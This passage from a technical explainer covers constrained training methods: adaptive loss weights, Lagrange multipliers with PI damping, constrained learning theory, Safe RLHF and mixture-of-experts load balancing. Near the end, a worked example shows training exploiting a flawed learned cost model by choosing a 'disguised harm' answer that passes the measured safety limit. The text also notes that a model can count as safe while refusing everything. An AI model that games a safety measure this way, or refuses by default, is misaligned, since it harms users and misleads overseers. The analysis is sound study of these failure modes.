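This was a single round of retraining, and it used preferences inferred from the list of faults instead of new choices by psychologists. Repeatedly collecting new human comparisons as the model changes might work better. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total drift *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by β*d* log *k*, but they did not test this.

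## Replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones

Baldo and colleagues changed their list of penalised faults during training, but kept the penalty for each fault at half a point. Other methods change the weights themselves. The name "adaptive weighting" is used for two aims. Loss balancing keeps one term of a loss from dominating the others and sets no target level. Multiplier methods raise a weight while the model breaks a stated limit and lower it when the model is within the limit by some margin.

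### Balancing the terms of a loss

The terms of a PINN's loss can differ in scale by a factor of millions, so training may reduce one and neglect the rest. Basir and Senocak (2021), in *Physics and Equality Constrained Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a remedy called learning-rate annealing, which sets the weights by comparing the terms' slopes. The weight on the equation residual stays at 1. For every other term, the algorithm divides the largest slope of the equation term by the average slope of that term, then moves the term's weight part of the way towards the result. Suppose the largest equation slope is 50, the average boundary slope is 0.1 and the boundary weight is 1. The target is then 500, and moving a tenth of the way raises the weight to 50.9. Other balancing methods equalise how fast the errors fall.

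Basir and Senocak agree that this improves on equal weights. But the slopes of the squared error and the weighted penalty cancel at the end of training whatever the weight is, so the designer cannot tell from their balance which weight gives a good compromise. In the temperature example, the squared error ends with a slope of −8 and the weighted penalty with a slope of +8 when the weight is 0.5. When the weight is 1, the slopes are −10.7 and +10.7.

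The rule can also make training diverge, because the weight grows without limit as the network learns the boundary values and the boundary slope approaches zero. With noisy measurements, the rule pushes the network to fit the noise. It also needs a separate gradient calculation for every term. On gas transport, Strelow and colleagues got better results from well-chosen constants than from automatic balancing.

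### Raising a weight until a limit holds

Multiplier methods start from the constrained problem, where *g*(*x*) is again the constrained quantity minus its limit. They use the Lagrangian, *f*(*x*) + λ*g*(*x*), which looks like a penalised loss with weight λ, but training minimises it over *x* and maximises it over λ ≥ 0. If *x* breaks the limit, raising λ increases the total without bound; otherwise, the maximum over λ is *f*(*x*). The *x* with the lowest maximum is therefore the best permitted solution.

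Gradient descent-ascent turns this into a training procedure:

1. Measure *g* for the current model.
2. Add *g* times a step size, called the dual step size, to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on *f* + λ*g* to update the model.
4. Repeat.

The weight λ rises while *g* is positive and falls while *g* is negative. It can settle only where the model is exactly at the limit, or where λ is zero and the limit does not matter. A fixed penalty is the special case where the dual step size is zero. In the temperature example, with a limit of 4 on the smoothness penalty, λ would settle at 0.5 in the ordinary week and at 1.5 in the week with twice the swings. The designer would not need to know either value.

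*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) describes classical dual ascent as minimising the Lagrangian completely before each change to the weight λ. That would mean retraining a neural network for every update, so deep learning usually takes one model step at a time. The weight and the model then keep adjusting to changes in each other.

The small problem from earlier, minimising (*x* − 2)² with *x* at most 1, shows what happens. The correct multiplier is 2. The table starts from the unconstrained solution, with a step size of 0.1 for *x* and 0.5 for λ:

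| Step | *x*, plain | λ, plain | *x*, damped | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 2.09 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.71 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 2.38 | 1.10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.99 | 1.04 | 1.99 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In the plain version, λ passes 2 by step 5 but keeps growing because *x* is still above the limit. By the time *x* reaches 1, λ is 2.7, and the excess weight pushes *x* down to 0.81. λ then falls too far, and *x* exceeds the limit again. The swings die out here, but in a non-convex problem they may not.

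### Damping and the augmented Lagrangian

The damped columns use a different rule for the weight:

change in λ = 0.5 × violation + 2 × (violation now − violation one step earlier)

Here *g* is the violation, which is negative when there is slack. While *g* is shrinking, the second part is negative and slows the growth of λ before it overshoots. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control. Over many steps, the first part sums to the total of all past violations (the integral), and the second sums to twice the current violation minus a constant (the proportional part).

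Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why this works. The augmented Lagrangian is a much older method, which adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. For a constraint *h*(*x*) = 0, it is

*f* + λ*h* + (*c*/2) × *h*²

The slope of the last part is *c* × *h* times the slope of *h*. A gradient step therefore weights the constraint by λ + *c* × *h*, the stored weight plus a multiple of the current violation. PI control produces the same sum. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, for equality constraints, the two methods produce the same sequence of model parameters if the damping coefficient equals *c* and the starting weights match. For inequalities, the paths can differ, but both methods settle at the same points.

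The squared term adds upward curvature around the solution. With enough damping and small enough steps, training that starts close to a local solution converges to it if the solution meets standard regularity conditions, and the method does not settle anywhere else. This is why Ramirez and colleagues could solve the cosine problem with PI control at every level they tested, although no fixed weight can do so and plain ascent did not converge.

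Too much damping can slow progress or make the steps unstable. In the small problem, a coefficient of 2 eventually removes about 20% of the remaining violation per step, a coefficient of 10 removes only about 4%, and a coefficient of 20 makes the steps unstable. The right amount depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance, so the designer still has to tune the coefficient.

The equivalence fails if the model takes several steps between changes to λ, or if the optimiser uses curvature, as L-BFGS does in many PINNs. In those cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

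Basir and Senocak do use the explicit version. Their objective is the equation residual, and the boundary and initial conditions are constraints with a separate multiplier at each point. In the earlier example of a wave that fades at the seam of a ring, the fixed weight kept the penalty for the mismatch small. A multiplier would keep growing for as long as the mismatch lasted. It would not help with a wave that fades between collocation points, because training never measures the residual there.

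Concentrating on the constraints too early can produce a trivial prediction that meets the boundary conditions without solving the equation. Basir and Senocak therefore update the multipliers only if the violation exceeds a small tolerance and has not dropped below a quarter of its last recorded value. They report errors orders of magnitude lower than those of existing physics-informed neural networks. In some experiments they also used a different network architecture, which may account for part of the improvement.

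### Twenty penalty weights and twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights on a deliberately simple task. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points in a plane, half of them in class 0 and half in class 1. The constraint required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes. These are some of the results:

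| Value | Probability, fixed weight | Accuracy, fixed weight | Probability, multiplier | Accuracy, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 penalty weights came within one percentage point of the target. The multiplier method did so with 15 of the 20 step sizes, and step sizes that differ by a factor of 1,000 can produce the same classifier. With the other five, the weight grew too slowly to reach its final value in 10,000 steps.

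The difference in accuracy, 84% against 74%, is weaker evidence. The classifier with 74% accuracy had overshot to a probability of 75%, so it met a stricter requirement. In the successful multiplier runs, λ ended at about 1.83, which lies between two of the penalty weights in the sweep. A fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have given much the same classifier, so the advantage of the multiplier method was that it avoided a search for the weight. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find a suitable one.

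Because only half of the points belong to class 0, the constraint itself made the classifier less accurate, and neither method could have revealed this.

Adapting the weight adds little computing time. Over five runs, the median training time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds on this task, or 5.2%. On the earlier task of recognising digits with half of a network's connections, it rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, or 1.6%. Both increases are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. Searching for a fixed weight on the digits task had taken seven runs.

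Multiplier methods did not always help larger image networks. In *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues reviewed work on outlining objects in images and estimating human poses in which multiplier methods did worse than simple squared penalties. They suggest several reasons, including that a multiplier can stay positive after the model has met its constraint, so training keeps pushing on a quantity that needs no further change. One study also enforced only a random subset of the constraints at each step, so the network could break the others again. Multiplier methods have since become a dominant approach to constrained deep learning, according to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, and PI control deals with some of the instability. The older results still justify comparing against a squared penalty.

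### From the training data to new data

A multiplier responds to violations on the training data, but the designer needs the constraint to hold on new data as well. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) works out when it will, using a standard definition of learning from examples extended to include constraints. Under this definition, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model must have a main loss within ε of the best permitted value, and each average constraint must hold to within ε on new data. A constraint on individual cases must hold for all but a fraction ε of them.

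Their first theorem covers a learner that finds the best model satisfying the constraints on the training sample. If the losses are bounded, the number of examples needed for each constraint is proportional to

(*d* + log(1/δ))/ε²

where *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of models is. Ordinary learning without constraints needs a number of the same form, so constraints do not make learning fundamentally harder. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many examples. For large neural networks, *d* is usually so big that the formula gives no useful number.

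The theorem assumes that the constrained problem can be solved, but that problem is non-convex for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro's second theorem still justifies using multipliers if the losses are convex in the model's output. With convex losses, a model that averages two models' outputs on every input has an error no greater than the average of their errors, and the same is true of its penalty. The trade-off curve therefore cannot bulge away from the origin, so each point on it can be reached with some weight. A network cannot represent every such average exactly, but a flexible one comes close.

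The remaining loss in performance is at most

(1 + sum of the multipliers) × *M* × ν

where ν is the largest error the network makes in imitating any function in the wider class, and *M* limits how fast the losses can change. Strict constraints have large multipliers, so they call for a more flexible network. The theorem also requires that some model keep every limit with room to spare. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues extended the theory to non-convex losses in 2023.

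Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without a constraint, the network changed its prediction for about 8% of people in the test set when their recorded gender was reversed. With a constraint on every training example, it did so for less than 1%. The constraint was hardest to meet for the people with the largest multipliers, who were more often non-white, born outside the United States or married.

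Their convergence theorem assumes that training nearly minimises the Lagrangian before each change to the multipliers. In the experiment, they changed the multipliers after every pass through the data, which the theorem does not cover. The results on new data also assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they give no guarantee for an emulator moved to a warmer climate, as in Beucler and colleagues' test.

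A system can also meet a limit on average length when most of its answers exceed that limit, which a designer may not want. With the three language models from the earlier example, a system could use the 100-word model for 40% of questions and the 200-word model for the rest. It would meet an average limit of 160 words and make 4 mistakes per hundred questions, compared with 6 for the 150-word model.

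### Language models with a limit on harm

Developers have used multipliers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the best-known early example, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harmfulness. It then maximised the average reward while requiring the average cost to stay below a threshold, with a multiplier that rose whenever the cost exceeded that threshold.

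On the test prompts, human labellers judged 53% of responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.5% from the final version. GPT-4 also rated the final version as more helpful. The drop in harmful responses would mean little without this gain in helpfulness because, according to the conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024), a model that refuses to answer can count as safe while helping no one.

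The limit applies to the average cost, so it does not rule out harmful responses. If 95 responses have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2, which is below a threshold of zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the stricter problem of limiting the cost of every possible response is hard to solve with neural networks.

Later methods tighten the limit or reduce the resources needed to enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the model to be safe with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* aims to reduce the large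 amount of memory needed for Dai and colleagues' approach, which involves training three models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which can sometimes enforce a limit exactly if the weight on violations is large enough.

A limit can also apply to the reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) combined several reward models, each of which measured one aspect of quality and was a useful guide only up to a certain score. They used multipliers as changing weights to keep every score within its useful range. They also found that the thresholds shift when the reward models are correlated, so testing each model separately would give the wrong limits.

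In the three-answer example from the previous section, the best KL weight gave an average proxy reward of 1.87. A developer who knew that number could stop at that reward instead of searching for the right KL weight.

But finding the threshold requires some measure of true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used this approach as a baseline, first trained several models without a KL penalty, plotted their reward against the score of a trusted "gold" model, and chose the most conservative turning point. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a way to search for the thresholds within a single run, but the search still needs an evaluation score to guide it.

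### Moving a constraint out of the loss

Many large language models divide part of their work among small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the router sends most tokens to the same few experts, the others receive too little training, and the computers that run the busy ones become a bottleneck. The primary training target is still to predict text well, and using the experts evenly is a constraint on how the model does this.

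The standard remedy is a penalty called an auxiliary loss. In the version given by *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), it is

weight × sum over experts of *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the expert's share of the tokens divided by its fair share, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives a sum of 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, with matching probabilities, the sum is 2.8 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.08. Training then lowers the favourite's probability on every token, including those it handles best.

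*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calls these unwanted effects interference gradients. Its method, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaces the penalty with an adjustable bias added to each expert's score before the router chooses among them. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the method updates the biases after each batch, lowering them for experts that received more tokens than average and raising them for those that received fewer.

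Suppose a token scores 0.60 with a busy expert and 0.50 with an idle one, and each batch changes a bias by 0.01. After six batches, the scores used to choose an expert are 0.54 and 0.56, so the token goes to the idle expert. The bias works much like a multiplier, since it accumulates past imbalances and stops changing on average once the load is even. Unlike a multiplier, it never enters the loss. Balancing still has a drawback, because the token goes to its second-choice expert, but the gradients come only from predicting text.

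In tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, the method gave better performance and balance than the auxiliary loss. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) suggests that this is because the auxiliary loss blurs the differences between the router's settings for different experts. When a model learns only from predicting text, a token changes the settings only for the experts it visits. The auxiliary loss makes the same token adjust the settings for every expert.

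In a model with 1 billion parameters, the experts stayed more distinct with the bias method. Their average similarity scores were 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13, substantially lower than with the auxiliary loss. However, the auxiliary-loss run also included a second penalty on the router, so load balancing may not account for the whole difference.

This solution works only if a setting directly controls the constrained quantity. A bias can redirect tokens, but no comparable setting makes an answer harmless or a forecast conserve energy.

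### Noisy measurements and impossible limits

Training a large model involves measuring the constraint on small batches, so the multiplier is updated from a noisy estimate. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter language model under a safety limit and estimated both the average reward and the average cost from batches.

Noise can keep a multiplier above zero even when the model meets its limit. Suppose the true average is 0.1 below the limit and batch estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. The multiplier drifts downwards but cannot go below zero, so random falls cannot fully cancel random rises. With a dual step size of 0.1, the multiplier would average about 0.4 if the model stayed the same. A step size of 0.01 cuts this to about 0.04, but the multiplier responds more slowly to real violations.

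Damping makes the noise worse because it depends on the difference between two noisy measurements. With the damped settings in the table above, a measurement error of 0.1 would typically shift λ by 0.05 through the ordinary part of the update and by 0.28 through the damping part.

When no model can meet all the limits, the multipliers' step sizes determine the compromise, just as fixed weights would. Suppose a river forecaster must predict a flow of at most 9 units to satisfy the water budget and at least 10 to match the gauge. Both multipliers rise forever, but the forecast settles at 9.5 if their step sizes are equal and at 9.8 if the gauge's step size is four times as large.

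The same conflict would arise if a designer required a PINN to match inaccurate data, such as the coarse simulation studied by Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues, and also satisfy the equation exactly. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that its constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

### A limit on the wrong quantity

A multiplier gives no such warning when the constraint measures the wrong thing. The cost in Dai and colleagues' method comes from a learned model, which can have the same kinds of errors as a reward model. Suppose a risky question has three possible answers:

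| Answer | Reward | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Careful help | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Disguised harm | 3 | −0.2 | 2 |

With a limit of zero on the average cost, all three answers appear safe. The multiplier falls to zero, and training selects the answer with disguised harm because it has the highest reward.

A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. If the average measured cost must be at most −0.3, the best policy gives the harmful answer seven times out of eight and refuses otherwise. Its average reward is 2.6, compared with 2.3 for the best mixture of harmful answers and careful help. The developer would see more refusals and a lower measured cost, but the true average cost would still be about 1.6.

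Chamon and Ribeiro caution that a model trained under constraints is not necessarily safe or fair, because the outcome depends on which constraints people choose. In their census experiment, for example, the network became insensitive to the recorded gender but could still treat men and women differently through other details in the records, such as occupation.
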